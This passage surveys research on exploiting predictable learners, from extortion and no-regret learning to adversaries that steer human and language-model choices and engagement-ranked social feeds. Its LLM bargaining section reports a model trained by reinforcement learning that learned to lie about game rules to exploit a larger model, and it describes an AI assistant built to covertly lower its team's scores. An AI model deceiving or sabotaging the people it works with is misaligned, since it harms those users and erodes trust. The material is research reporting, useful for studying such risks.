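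Later experiments suggest that extortion between people needs some outside source of power. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people try to extort but succeed only in games where extortion can be part of an equilibrium. In other games, their attempts made cooperation collapse. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some players could replace their partners. The 13 of these players who extorted their partners earned an average of 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for the 16 who did not, and their partners' earnings fell from 22.1 to 16.1. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, extortionate players earned less than generous ones from the game itself, and extortion paid off only once the experimenters added a €10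 bonus.

### Profiting from a fixed learning rule

Software often adapts by a published rule, and an opponent who knows the rule can plan around it. Many systems use no-regret learning. A player's regret is the difference between what it earned and what it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round. A learning rule is no-regret if this difference, averaged over rounds, shrinks toward zero as the game goes on. Several popular no-regret rules are also mean-based, meaning they almost always choose the action that would have earned the most so far.

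In *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) asked how much a seller could earn from a buyer that uses no-regret learning to bid. The question matters in practice because, as they note, earlier research found that most advertisers' bids on Bing were consistent with no-regret learning.

In their example, a seller offers one item a round. The item is worth 1/4 to the buyer half the time, 1/2 a quarter of the time and 1 a quarter of the time, and the buyer keeps separate totals for each value. The best fixed price earns the seller an average of 1/4 a round, or 300 over 1,200 rounds. Suppose the seller instead gives the item away whenever the buyer bids 1 in the first 600 rounds, then charges 1 for the same bid in the remaining rounds.

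When the item is worth 1/2, the buyer gains 1/2 from each free item and later loses 1/2 on each purchase. Its total for bidding 1 reaches zero only at the end, so it keeps paying twice what the item is worth. When the item is worth 1/4, that total reaches zero at round 800 and the buyer stops. The seller collects 200 from rounds 601 to 800, when the buyer always buys, and another 200 from the last 400 rounds, when it buys half the time. The seller earns 400 in all, a third more than it would from the best fixed price.

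With more bidding options and carefully timed prices, the seller can collect almost the item's full value to the buyer, close to 600 in this example. The same scheme works for any distribution of the buyer's values, but it requires a buyer that will consider bidding more than the item is worth. A mean-based buyer that never overbids is harder to exploit, but a seller can still get 350 from it by lowering the minimum bid partway through.

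Braverman and colleagues also designed a no-regret rule that resists all such schemes, so in the long run the seller can do no better than charge the best fixed price. When the item is worth 1/2, a buyer using this rule also compares its results with what it would have earned by acting as it does when the item is worth 1/4. Here, the comparison would show that it could have earned more by quitting at round 800, as it does when the item is worth 1/4.

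Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, extended the analysis from auctions to two-player games in general. Their benchmark is the Stackelberg value, which is what a player could earn by publicly committing to a policy and letting the other side best-respond. Under mild assumptions, a player facing any no-regret target can earn at least about this much per round. The player can earn more against some mean-based targets, as this game shows (the player's payoff comes first in each cell):

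| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, slightly above 0 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. If the player commits to Bottom more than half the time, the target chooses Middle and the player loses 2 a round. If the player commits to Bottom half the time or less, the player averages at most 0 a round whichever column the target chooses.

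But the player can choose Top for the first half of the game and Bottom for the second. During the first half, the target settles on Left, and the total that Middle would have earned falls far below zero. After the switch, Left's total quickly drops below Right's, so the target moves to Right and the player earns 2 a round. Middle would now earn the target 1 a round, but its earlier losses keep its total below Right's until the game is nearly over. The player averages about 1 a round over the whole game.

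A stricter learning rule, called no-swap-regret, prevents this. For each action, it checks whether another action would have done better in the rounds when it chose that one. In the example, Middle would have done better than Right in the rounds when the learner played Right. Deng and colleagues prove that no opponent can average more than the Stackelberg value against such a rule in the long run. The same limit applies to any no-regret target that has only two actions or plays a constant-sum game, where the two players' payoffs always add up to the same amount. A no-regret rule is therefore enough in rock-paper-scissors, where an opponent can at best break even against it in the long run.

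A player with low regret can still earn less than it could have, because regret is calculated as if the other side would have made the same moves whatever the player did. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting would have earned more against any fixed sequence of moves, so a no-regret player ends up defecting almost every time. Nobody can extort it, but it also misses the gains from working with a partner who would have rewarded cooperation.

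These results show what a player can achieve when it knows the game and the target's type of learning rule. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) examines how long it takes to discover the best commitment through play. In one family of games, the number of rounds needed grows exponentially with the number of actions against mean-based rules, but only polynomially against any no-swap-regret rule. Adding targets can also weaken the guarantee. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two no-regret targets in which the player earns less than the Stackelberg value.

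### Limiting the risk of a wrong opponent model

An exploiter that is wrong about its target can lose badly, as a rock-paper-scissors player who always chooses paper would against an opponent who switched to scissors. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) measured this risk in two-player Texas hold'em in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*. They modeled seven poker programs from their play, typically over 5 million hands each, and computed an approximate best response to each model.

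The best response to one weak program, A60, won 2,170 millibets a hand from it but lost between 305 and 701 to each of the other seven programs in the test. (A millibet is a thousandth of the smaller bet, and a player who always folds loses 750.) A program close to equilibrium beat all seven modeled programs, but it won only 93 from A60. Small errors in the model also reduced winnings. Two of the programs differed only in how long their developers had run the same calculation, yet the best response to one won about 30% less from the other than the best response to that other program did.

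Johanson and colleagues' compromise, the restricted Nash response, treats doubt about the model as part of the game. With probability $p$, the opponent has to follow the model $\sigma_{\text{fix}}$. Otherwise, it can play anything, including the best reply to the exploiter's own policy. In a two-player zero-sum game, the exploiter therefore chooses the policy $\sigma$ that maximizes

$$p\,u(\sigma, \sigma_{\text{fix}}) + (1-p)\,\min_{\sigma'} u(\sigma, \sigma')$$

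where $u$ is the exploiter's average payoff. At $p = 1$ this is an ordinary best response, and at $p = 0$ it is equilibrium play. For the rock-paper-scissors opponent from the first section, who plays rock half the time, the solutions are:

| Confidence in the model, $p$ | Restricted Nash response | Gain per round if the model is right | Worst-case loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
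| Between 2/3 and 8/9 | Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Above 8/9 | Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |

The middle policy keeps two-thirds of the gain with a third of the risk. Johanson and colleagues found an even better tradeoff in poker, where giving up a small part of the winnings made the exploiter much harder to exploit. They also proved that no policy with the same limit on worst-case losses wins more against the model than a restricted Nash response.

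This calculation needs the whole game at once, which is impractical for very large games. Programs for such games look only a few moves ahead and typically assume perfect play after that, so they miss mistakes the opponent makes later. Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025), in *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*, used the opponent model for the later moves too. In poker and Battleship, this more than doubled the winnings against opponents whose mistakes came late in the game.

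These safeguards protect the exploiter, but a target that behaves exactly as the model predicts still loses most of what it would lose to a best response.

### A language model that learned to exploit a larger one

An AI agent that bargains for its user is a fixed target if its developer has locked its settings. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested whether another model could learn to exploit such an agent in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. They designed Trust-and-Split, a bargaining game in which two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds.

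At the start of each round, each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and the two hands always differ. Each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each player sends one message and then proposes how many coins to take. If the proposals total more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to them. Both players see the hands and proposals before the next round, so they can find out who lied.

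The best joint plan is for both players to tell the truth and give every coin to the player with the winning hand. That produces 100 points a round, or an average of 50 each, since each player has the winning hand half the time. If both players always demand everything, they average 27.5 each.

Piche and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model with about 7 billion parameters, to maximize its own score. Its opponent was a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with roughly 17 times as many parameters. The smaller model did poorly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, and its reward kept rising while the larger model's fell. The result is an average over three training runs, each taking about 56 hours on a single H100 graphics processor.

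One of the learner's tricks was to lie about the rules. When it held scissors and GPT-OSS-120B held rock, it claimed that scissors beat rock, that the coins were therefore worth more to it, and that GPT-OSS-120B should ask for fewer. The larger model accepted this. As with KataGo's rings, a strong system missed something a beginner would notice. In an example Piche and colleagues examined, GPT-OSS-120B had reasoned about the arithmetic but not about whether its opponent was deceiving it.

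The learner found a similar weakness in GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model from OpenAI, after about 150 steps. The researchers ran this experiment only once, because it cost about $300 in fees and OpenAI limited how fast they could query the model. Both targets ran at their low reasoning setting. The experiments don't show whether the trick would work on the same models if they reasoned for longer, or on stronger models.

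The learner deceived without being instructed to, because its reward counted only its own points and deception earned more. Piche and colleagues also trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families against copies of themselves, rewarding each player for its own score. In all three games they tested, including the prisoner's dilemma, the models came to play greedily. In Trust-and-Split, they reported their hands truthfully but still demanded all the coins.

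### Reciprocity as protection

Piche and colleagues then trained Qwen with Advantage Alignment, a method that Juan Duque and colleagues had developed for smaller neural networks. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces an action according to its advantage, which is how much better things turned out for the agent than expected. Advantage Alignment adds a term for the other player. The credit for the agent's action in round $t$ is

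$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma\, A^2_t \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{\,t-k} A^1_k$$

Here $A^1$ is the agent's own advantage and $A^2$ is the other player's. The sum measures how well the agent has done so far, and $\gamma$, which is slightly below 1, gives recent rounds more weight. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the added term. If recent rounds have gone well for the agent, the sum is positive, and training reinforces actions that help the other player. If the other player has been grabbing all the coins, the sum is negative, and training reinforces actions that hurt that player. The agent therefore learns to behave much like tit-for-tat.

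Piche and colleagues paired the resulting agents with greedy ones, trained only for their own score, and with cooperative ones, trained for the total score of both players. Average points per round in Trust-and-Split were:

| First player | Second player | First player's score | Second player's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative | Cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
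| Cooperative | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The greedy agent lowered its cooperative partner's score by about 32 points a round and earned less than one point more than two cooperative agents earn together. An Advantage Alignment agent lost very little to the same greedy agent.

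Piche and colleagues then repeated the earlier attack, training a new learner to maximize its own score against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent. Across eight runs, the learner failed to exploit the agent and converged on cooperation. The prisoner's dilemma illustrates why. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, a player who always defects earns 14, while one who always cooperates earns 30. Press and Dyson note that tit-for-tat belongs to the same family as the extortion strategies, with a factor of 1. It forces the two average scores to be equal, so the other player can raise its own score only by raising both. Like GPT-OSS-120B, the Advantage Alignment agent did not adapt, but the best response to it was to cooperate.

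Reciprocity protects the agent that practices it more than the agents it plays against. Advantage Alignment agents exploited unconditional cooperators, scoring 44.9 to the cooperators' 37.1. Preventing this would require changing what the agent is rewarded for.

The training is also unreliable. Two of the eight Trust-and-Split runs ended in greedy play. When Piche and colleagues applied the method to a different model, Olmo 3 7B, without retuning the method, all three runs broke down into malformed text. The method requires access to the other player's rewards during training, though not afterward, and the experiments covered only two-player games. Instructing an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the bargaining games.

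A longer or different attack might still exploit these agents, as new adversaries exploited several KataGo defenses. Each attack on an Advantage Alignment agent took about 12 hours on one graphics processor, while the attack on GPT-OSS-120B took 56 hours, probably in part because the larger model takes longer to run.

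## Reward schedules that steer human choices in the laboratory

The learners in the Go and bargaining experiments practiced against frozen programs, which can play any number of games. People are slower and more expensive to practice on, and their behavior can't be held fixed, so researchers have fitted models to records of human choices and trained systems against those models. In laboratory tasks, these systems have steered people toward one of two equally good options, caused them to make more mistakes and profited from their trust.

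### Training against a model of people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, began by recording people doing a task under ordinary conditions, with rewards or stimuli arriving at random. They then trained a small recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory and updates it after every event, to predict each person's next choice. Training adjusts the network's settings $\Theta$ to make the recorded choices as likely as possible:

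$$\min_{\Theta}\; -\sum_{n}\sum_{t} \log \hat\pi_T(a^n_t \mid h^n_t;\, \Theta)$$

Here $a^n_t$ is what person $n$ chose on trial $t$, $h^n_t$ is everything that had happened to that person up to then, and $\hat\pi_T$ is the probability that the network gave to the choice. The researchers limited the network's memory to between three and ten numbers because a larger network might make poor predictions in situations that the records did not cover.

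The researchers then froze the network and used it as a simulated person to train a second system, the adversary. The adversary controlled part of what the simulated person experienced, such as which choices would earn a reward. It scored a point whenever the simulated person did what the researchers had specified, and reinforcement learning moved it toward the strategy that would score the most points.

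Finally, the researchers ran the trained adversary on new people. In two of the three experiments, the frozen network ran alongside it, taking in each person's choices and rewards and updating its memory. The adversary used that memory to select what the person would experience next.

Training an adversary takes too many trials to be practical with people, so the method uses a model of people built from records of their ordinary behavior. The same model can be used to train adversaries with different goals.

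### Equal rewards, unequal choices

In the first experiment, participants chose between a left and a right square 100 times. After each choice, a smiley or sad face showed whether they had earned a cent, but they never learned what the other square would have paid. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether each square would pay. It had to place exactly 25 rewards on each over the session, so it could not make one square pay more often overall. The researchers picked one square in advance as the favored option, and the adversary scored a point each time a person chose it.

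Dezfouli and colleagues fitted their model to data from 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. These 157 participants chose the favored option 70% of the time on average. The adversary did somewhat better against the model itself, at 76.4%, perhaps because the test participants came from a different group than the people whose data were used to fit the model.

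The adversary could do this because a reward counts toward the 25 even if nobody collects it. If a person is 90% likely to choose the favored option on a given trial, a reward placed on the other option has only a 10% chance of being found. If the adversary placed all 25 of the other option's rewards on such trials, the person would find an average of 2.5 of them, compared with 12.5 for a person choosing at random. Dezfouli and colleagues call this "burning" the rewards.

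Simulated sessions against the model show how the adversary created those moments. It began by rewarding the favored option on every trial. Once the simulated person had settled on that option, the adversary started using up the other option's rewards. It also rewarded the favored option less often, which hardly changed the person's choices and saved some rewards for later. When the simulated person switched to the other option, the adversary briefly rewarded the favored option more often.

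One simulated person tended to alternate, usually going back to the favored option on the next trial after trying the other option and getting nothing. The adversary responded by placing a reward on the other option immediately after each visit to it, when the person was about to switch back.

### Why the adversaries did not transfer

Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that researchers often use as a model of human learning. A simple Q-learner keeps an estimate $Q$ of what each option pays. After choosing option $a$ and receiving reward $r$, it moves that option's estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way toward the result:

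$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \alpha\,(r - Q(a))$$

A Q-learner more often chooses the option with the higher estimated value. The researchers fitted their network to the choices of 1,000 simulated Q-learners without giving it this rule. The adversary they trained against the network steered actual Q-learners to the favored option 73.4% of the time.

They then swapped the two adversaries in simulation. The table shows how often each simulated player chose the favored option:

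| Adversary trained on | Against simulated Q-learners | Against simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learners | 73.8% | 58.1% |
| People | 55.2% | 76.4% |

With 50% as the baseline, each swapped adversary had less than a third of the effect of the adversary trained for that player.

The two adversaries learned different schedules. A Q-learner's estimate of an option changes only when it chooses that option, so a few early rewards on the favored side, with none on the other, kept Q-learners choosing the favored option 70 to 80% of the time through the first half of the session. Their adversary saved the other option's rewards for late in the session and offset them with a dense burst of rewards on the favored side. The schedule for people depended more on predicting particular choices, including the return to the favored option after an unrewarded choice of the other. A basic Q-learner doesn't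 habitually alternate between options, so rewards timed to fit people's alternation are probably badly timed for it.

The swap indicates that most of the effect came from the adversaries exploiting regularities specific to their targets. If control of the rewards alone had produced the 70%, either adversary should have achieved it against either player.

### Inducing mistakes and building trust

In the second experiment, the adversary controlled the stimuli instead of the rewards. Participants had to press the space bar when they saw one shape, such as an orange circle, and do nothing when they saw another, such as a blue triangle. The first shape appeared in 90% of the 350 trials, so pressing became automatic and people sometimes pressed for the second shape too. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes.

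Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the model to 770 people who had seen the shapes in random order. The adversary used only how far the session had gone and how many of each shape had appeared, with no information about the individual it faced. Even so, 139 new participants made an average of 11.7 errors when the adversary chose the order, compared with 9.5 under random order. The analysis left out people with 32 or more errors in either condition, so the increase does not come from a few people who had stopped paying attention.

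In the random-order data, people were more likely to press by mistake later in the task, and the adversary moved more of the rare shapes toward the end. It did not put them all there, probably because people would stay alert through a short stretch full of rare shapes. It exploited a tendency of the population because it could not observe individuals.

The third experiment was a ten-round trust game. In each round, an investor receives 20 units of money, worth a cent each, and decides how much to send to a trustee. The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee chooses what share to return. People played the investor and the adversary played the trustee, returning 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. The model was fitted to data from 232 people who had faced random repayments and had generally invested more after a larger one.

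The researchers trained one adversary to maximize its own earnings and tested it on 209 people. It made high repayments at first and then cut them sharply. If someone invested very little in the early rounds, it returned as much as 75% to encourage larger investments. It returned nothing in the last round, since no more investments would follow. It earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random.

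A second adversary, tested on 155 people, lost points according to the gap between the two players' total earnings at the end. If the investor sends $x$ units and the trustee returns a share $p$, the two earn the same amount in that round when

$$20 - x + 3xp = 3x(1-p)$$

For an investment of 10 units, the fair share is a third. For an investment below 5, the investor comes out ahead even if the trustee keeps everything. The adversary therefore could not reach a fair result just by balancing each round. It made generous early repayments to raise investment and then kept repayments roughly in proportion to what people sent. The final gap in earnings was smaller than with either random repayments or the selfish adversary.

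The two adversaries learned from the same model of the participants and differed only in their reward signal. Both learned to build trust first, but one then used it to take more for itself, while the other used it to reach a more equal split.

### The choice engineering competition

The task with two squares comes from a competition that Dan and Loewenstein announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019). They wanted to find out whether quantitative models of choice steer people better than psychological rules of thumb. They call the first approach choice engineering and the second choice architecture. Entrants had to get people to choose a favored option as often as possible, with exactly 25 rewards on each option over 100 trials.

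In the competition's static track, entrants submitted one schedule for everyone. In the dynamic track, they submitted a program that placed each reward based on the person's earlier choices. The rules allow about $6 \times 10^{46}$ static schedules, so nobody can find the best one by trying them all on people. To help entrants calibrate their models, the organizers released data on more than 500 people. The data on 400 of them came from 20 random schedules that followed the rules, according to *Model Calibration (prior to the competition)*.

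Dan and Loewenstein illustrated the problem with a simulated Q-learner. They compared a rule of thumb, which puts all the favored option's rewards first and all the other option's rewards last, with schedules optimized for two different models of choice. One was Q-learning, and the other was CATIE, which combines several tendencies, including inertia, exploration and following trends. The simulated Q-learner chose the favored option this often:

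| Basis of the schedule | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb | 55% | not tested |
| Optimized for Q-learning | 64% | 70% |
| Optimized for CATIE | 53% | 52% |

Here too, a model of the wrong target was nearly useless, and worse than the rule of thumb.

The organizers tested the entries on 3,521 people through Mechanical Turk. The highest-scoring entry was RaCaS, short for "Regularity as Carrot and Stick", a dynamic program by Haran Shani-Narkiss and Oren Amsalem. The designers got the idea from watching colleagues try earlier schedules, according to their account, *Behind RaCaS*. The colleagues kept saying they had figured out the logic, which suggested that people enjoy finding a pattern and might stay with an option that offers one.

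The program in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) starts by rewarding every second choice of the favored option. The interval grows to five choices by the middle of the session and shrinks to three by the end. If the person tries the other option, the pattern stops and resumes only after they commit to the favored option again. After ten unrewarded choices in a row, the program returns to an easier version of the pattern. It places the other option's rewards on trials when the favored option also carries one, or leaves them until the end.

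Two nearly identical versions of RaCaS scored 70.4% and 69.2%, or 69.8% combined. Both significantly outperformed the best static schedule, by about 5 percentage points.

The organizers' announcement seems to contradict this. Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025) reports that the most effective schedule was based on CATIE and significantly outperformed schedules based on Q-learning or intuition, whereas RaCaS used no quantitative model of choice.

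The announcement most likely refers only to the static track. The Choice Engineering Competition named separate winners for the two tracks, and Shani-Narkiss and colleagues describe the organizers' 2023 preprint as an account of the static track. If so, a model produced the best fixed schedule and a hand-designed program produced the best adaptive one.

Even in the static track, the model's advantage was small. The CATIE schedule may have beaten the intuitive schedules as a group, but *Behind RaCaS* reports that the same team's best static schedule, also designed by hand, reached about 64% and did not differ significantly from the winner. That schedule put the favored option's rewards early and hid the other option's rewards just after a win, when people seldom switch.

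The competition therefore does not show that either approach is generally better. In a separate experiment with the same task, the adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues trained on a neural network reached 70%, about the same as RaCaS. Reacting to the person probably mattered more than how the designers arrived at the schedule. A dynamic program can wait until a particular person is committed to the target option before it places a reward on the other one, where that person is unlikely to collect it, while a static schedule must be timed in advance for when most people will be committed.

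It is also unclear how much of RaCaS's success came from the pattern. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues conclude that people value regularity for its own sake, but RaCaS also hid the other option's rewards, which would make the favored option look better even to someone indifferent to patterns. They acknowledge that a feeling of control or a dislike of uncertainty could also explain the result. Separating these explanations would require a version that hides rewards just as well but delivers them at irregular intervals.

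### What steering cost the participants

The equal-rewards rule limits how much a participant can lose. Someone who always chooses the favored option collects all 25 of its rewards, which is also the average total for someone who chooses between the two options at random. However, a participant who always chooses the favored option misses the extra rewards they could have earned by exploring and learning when each option gives a reward.

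Under RaCaS, participants lost nearly all of those extra rewards. They collected about 25.4 rewards on average, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing and among the lowest results in the competition. People facing the other algorithms averaged roughly 29 or 30. The difference was only about 4 cents on top of a fixed payment of 40 cents, but it was still a loss by the participants' own standard, since they were trying to collect as many rewards as possible.

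The people whom RaCaS steered least collected the most rewards. Those who chose the favored option between 40 and 60% of the time averaged 28 rewards, compared with 24.6 for everyone else. This was partly because RaCaS often had many of the other option's rewards left to place in the last few trials, and only people who were still exploring found them.

Participants saw only the results of their own choices, from which they could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the favored option was better. About three-quarters of the rewards they found came from that option, and it also produced a reward more often per choice. When they tried the other option, they often found nothing, so they tried it less, which made its rewards even easier to hide.

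Dezfouli and colleagues' trust game allowed larger losses. An investor could keep 20 units a round, or 200 in total, by sending nothing, but could end a round with zero by sending everything to a trustee that returned nothing. People kept investing with the selfish adversary, which earned an average of 273 units, more than they did.

### Language models as targets

In *Adversarial Testing in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied the method to four language models that are now several generations old. They presented the choice as a story in which a space explorer visits Planet X or Planet Y to look for gold coins. Each prompt included the results of earlier visits. For each language model, they recorded 100 or 200 sessions with random rewards, fitted a separate neural network to the choices, and trained an adversary to steer the explorer to Planet X.

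| Language model | Chose Planet X with random rewards | Chose Planet X with the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30% | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 57% | 93% |
| Gemini-1.5 | 38% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62% | 95% |

Three of the four models were much easier to steer than people because they hardly explored. They tried both planets briefly, then stayed with the one where they found a coin. After an unrewarded choice, they switched planets roughly 40 percentage points less often than people did. Once an adversary had established a preference for Planet X, it could use up nearly all of Planet Y's rewards undetected. GPT-3.5 was harder to keep on Planet X because it began to switch when that planet's rewards ran out.

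The order changed in the trust game. GPT-3.5 kept investing despite low repayments, and the selfish adversary earned 377 units from it, more than it earned from people. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 invested so little that they finished ahead of the adversary. When the trustee was fair, they also kept reducing their investments, and both sides earned little. Gemini-1.5 was very easy to steer between planets but fairly hard to exploit as an investor, earning 224 units to the selfish adversary's 205. How exploitable a system is in one task is therefore a poor guide to how exploitable it is in another.

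The lack of exploration persisted in somewhat newer models. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) tested GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5 and DeepSeek on two options that each paid a quarter of the time. Their choices were often close to even on average but varied widely between sessions. In one setting, DeepSeek chose each option 50% of the time with a standard deviation of 45 percentage points, compared with 18 for people. The maximum is about 50, reached when every session sticks to a single option, so most sessions must have come close to doing that. The study did not train adversaries against these models, but the same behavior made the older ones easy to steer.

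How much a model explores also depends on the wording of the task. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) found that language models explore less when the options have informative labels, which helps if the labels point to the better option but hurts badly if they point to the worse one. The names Planet X and Planet Y are nearly neutral, so an adversary that could also choose the labels might need fewer rewards to steer a model.

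Web agents, which browse and choose for their users, face more realistic forms of steering. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* tested language models with default options, recommendations and highlighted information, and found that they responded in systematically different ways from people. Some models decided without gathering any information, while others paid for far too much. Adding examples to the prompt made some models gather information more like people do but did little to reduce their sensitivity to nudges.

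### Small stakes, short tasks and adaptation

The participants in these experiments had little reason to be careful. They made 100 quick choices in a session, and learning that the other square was just as good was worth a few cents. If a month's wages were at stake, more people would presumably explore, take notes or become suspicious. None of these experiments varied the stakes, so they cannot show how much the effect would shrink at higher stakes.

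The effect was very large by the standards of research on influencing choices. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues measured a standardized effect of 1.16 for RaCaS, which they contrast with an average of 0.04 for nudges, small changes in how a choice is presented. The nudge estimate comes from a meta-analysis that corrected for the tendency to publish positive results. But a typical nudge changes one feature of one decision, while RaCaS controlled every reward for 100 decisions in a row and participants had no other source of information. The laboratory results therefore apply best to situations where one party controls most of the feedback that a person receives. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues agree that the effect may be weaker outside the laboratory, but they think a tuned version would steer people more strongly because they made several design choices arbitrarily.

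People showed little sign of adapting within a session. Their average preference for the option RaCaS favored grew through most of the 100 trials. However, the organizers aimed to test each person only once, and they did not tell participants that a program was placing the rewards to influence them. A person who played ten sessions, or who knew about burned rewards, might do much better by checking the other option regularly and late in the session.

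In *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement*, participants did learn to beat exploitable rock-paper-scissors opponents, even when this meant abandoning a move that had just won. But every round of that game shows both players' moves. In the task with two squares, participants never saw the rewards they had missed, so they lacked the evidence they needed to change their minds.

*Learning to Lie* (2025) tested a longer and more social form of manipulation. Teams of people worked with an AI assistant that behaved normally for ten rounds and then tried to lower the team's score for the next fifteen. When the assistant was trained on a machine-learning model of human behavior, the 13 teams working with it scored significantly below the level projected from their first ten rounds. They did not adapt quickly enough to cancel the attack. The drop was not significant for the 12 teams whose assistant was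 trained on a hand-built psychological model. These projections are a weaker comparison than a control group of teams that were not attacked.

The adversary's model would also become less accurate if people adapted to it. Dezfouli and colleagues fitted their networks to people who were not facing an adversary, so the predictions can fail when an adversary creates situations that those people never met. They propose collecting data from sessions with the adversary, refitting the network, retraining the adversary and repeating the process. *Deep mechanism design* points out that people who know their choices will train such a system could try to influence the result by behaving differently while it collects data. That would take some coordination, because one person's choices make up a tiny part of the data. In the laboratory, the adversary had trained on simulated people for hundreds of thousands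 of steps before the experiment, while each participant had 100 choices in which to notice the steering.

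## Social media feeds ranked by engagement

A system that ranks social media posts can learn users' habits from the users themselves, who react to posts every day, often for years, while the software records what they do. It doesn't need simulated people to practice on, as the laboratory adversaries did. The ranking system is the learner, the users are the target, and the reward signal is engagement, which includes clicks, replies, viewing time and any other reaction the software can count. Ranking clearly raises engagement, but it is much harder to establish whether users lose anything by it.

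### From predicted reactions to a ranking

A feed usually has more posts available than anyone will read, so the system has to decide which come first. For each post, it estimates how likely the user is to react in each of several ways. It then adds up the estimates, giving some reactions more weight than others:

$$\text{score}(i) = \sum_k w_k\, \hat P(\text{reaction } k \mid \text{the user sees post } i)$$

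*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports that in April 2023 the algorithm of Twitter, now called X, predicted ten kinds of engagement. These included retweeting, replying, watching an embedded video and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. TikTok's algorithm reportedly predicted how long people would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment on it.

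The weights make a large difference. X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, as Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, point out, citing code that Twitter published in 2023. Suppose a feed uses only those two reactions, with weights of 27 and 1, to choose between two invented posts:

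| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 10% | 0.2% | 0.10 + 0.054 = 0.154 |
| An insult to the user's political party | 2% | 1% | 0.02 + 0.27 = 0.29 |

The user is five times as likely to like the photo, but the insult ranks first. With equal weights, the photo would win easily.

Engineers set the weights, and the system learns the probabilities from past reactions. If people reliably reply to insults, the system learns to predict those replies and ranks the insults higher, without anyone having to decide that it should. The ranking approximates a best response to users' habits, with engagement as the payoff.

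Ranking by engagement also changes the data the system learns from next. People can react only to posts they see, so a feed that leads with insults collects many replies to insults and little evidence of how people react to photos. Milli and colleagues also describe slower effects. People are more inclined to follow accounts that appear in their feeds, and writers may learn to produce whatever the ranking rewards. Over time, even a feed that shows the newest posts from followed accounts would contain more of what the ranking favored.

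Ranked feeds can also shift users' opinions. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a seven-week experiment in 2023 that randomly assigned active American users of X to a ranked or a chronological feed. Switching from chronological to ranked increased engagement and moved political opinions in a conservative direction. Earlier experiments that switched off ranking on Meta's platforms found no political effects, so the result may not apply to every feed. But where a feed can change what people want, it can gain engagement by doing so, which is why some researchers propose penalties for changing users' preferences.

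### When longer visits are worth less

A well-meaning platform could still go wrong by treating engagement as a sign of what people want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been fine.

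Their model divides the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. The impulsive self responds only to the item on the screen. If the item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop; otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, knowing how much a typical visit is worth.

Four quantities determine what happens:

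- $\bar v$ is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- $W$ is the value of what the user could have done with that time instead.
- $q$ is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self is still interested.
- $p$ is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call its "moreishness".

The reflective self stays interested for an average of $1/(1-q)$ items and gains $\bar v - W$ from each. After that it would like to leave, but the visit continues for as long as the items keep appealing to the impulsive self. This lasts another $p/(1-p)$ items on average, and each costs the user $W$. The average length of a visit, $T$, and its average net value, $S$, are therefore

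$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If $S$ would be negative, the reflective self stays away and both numbers are zero.

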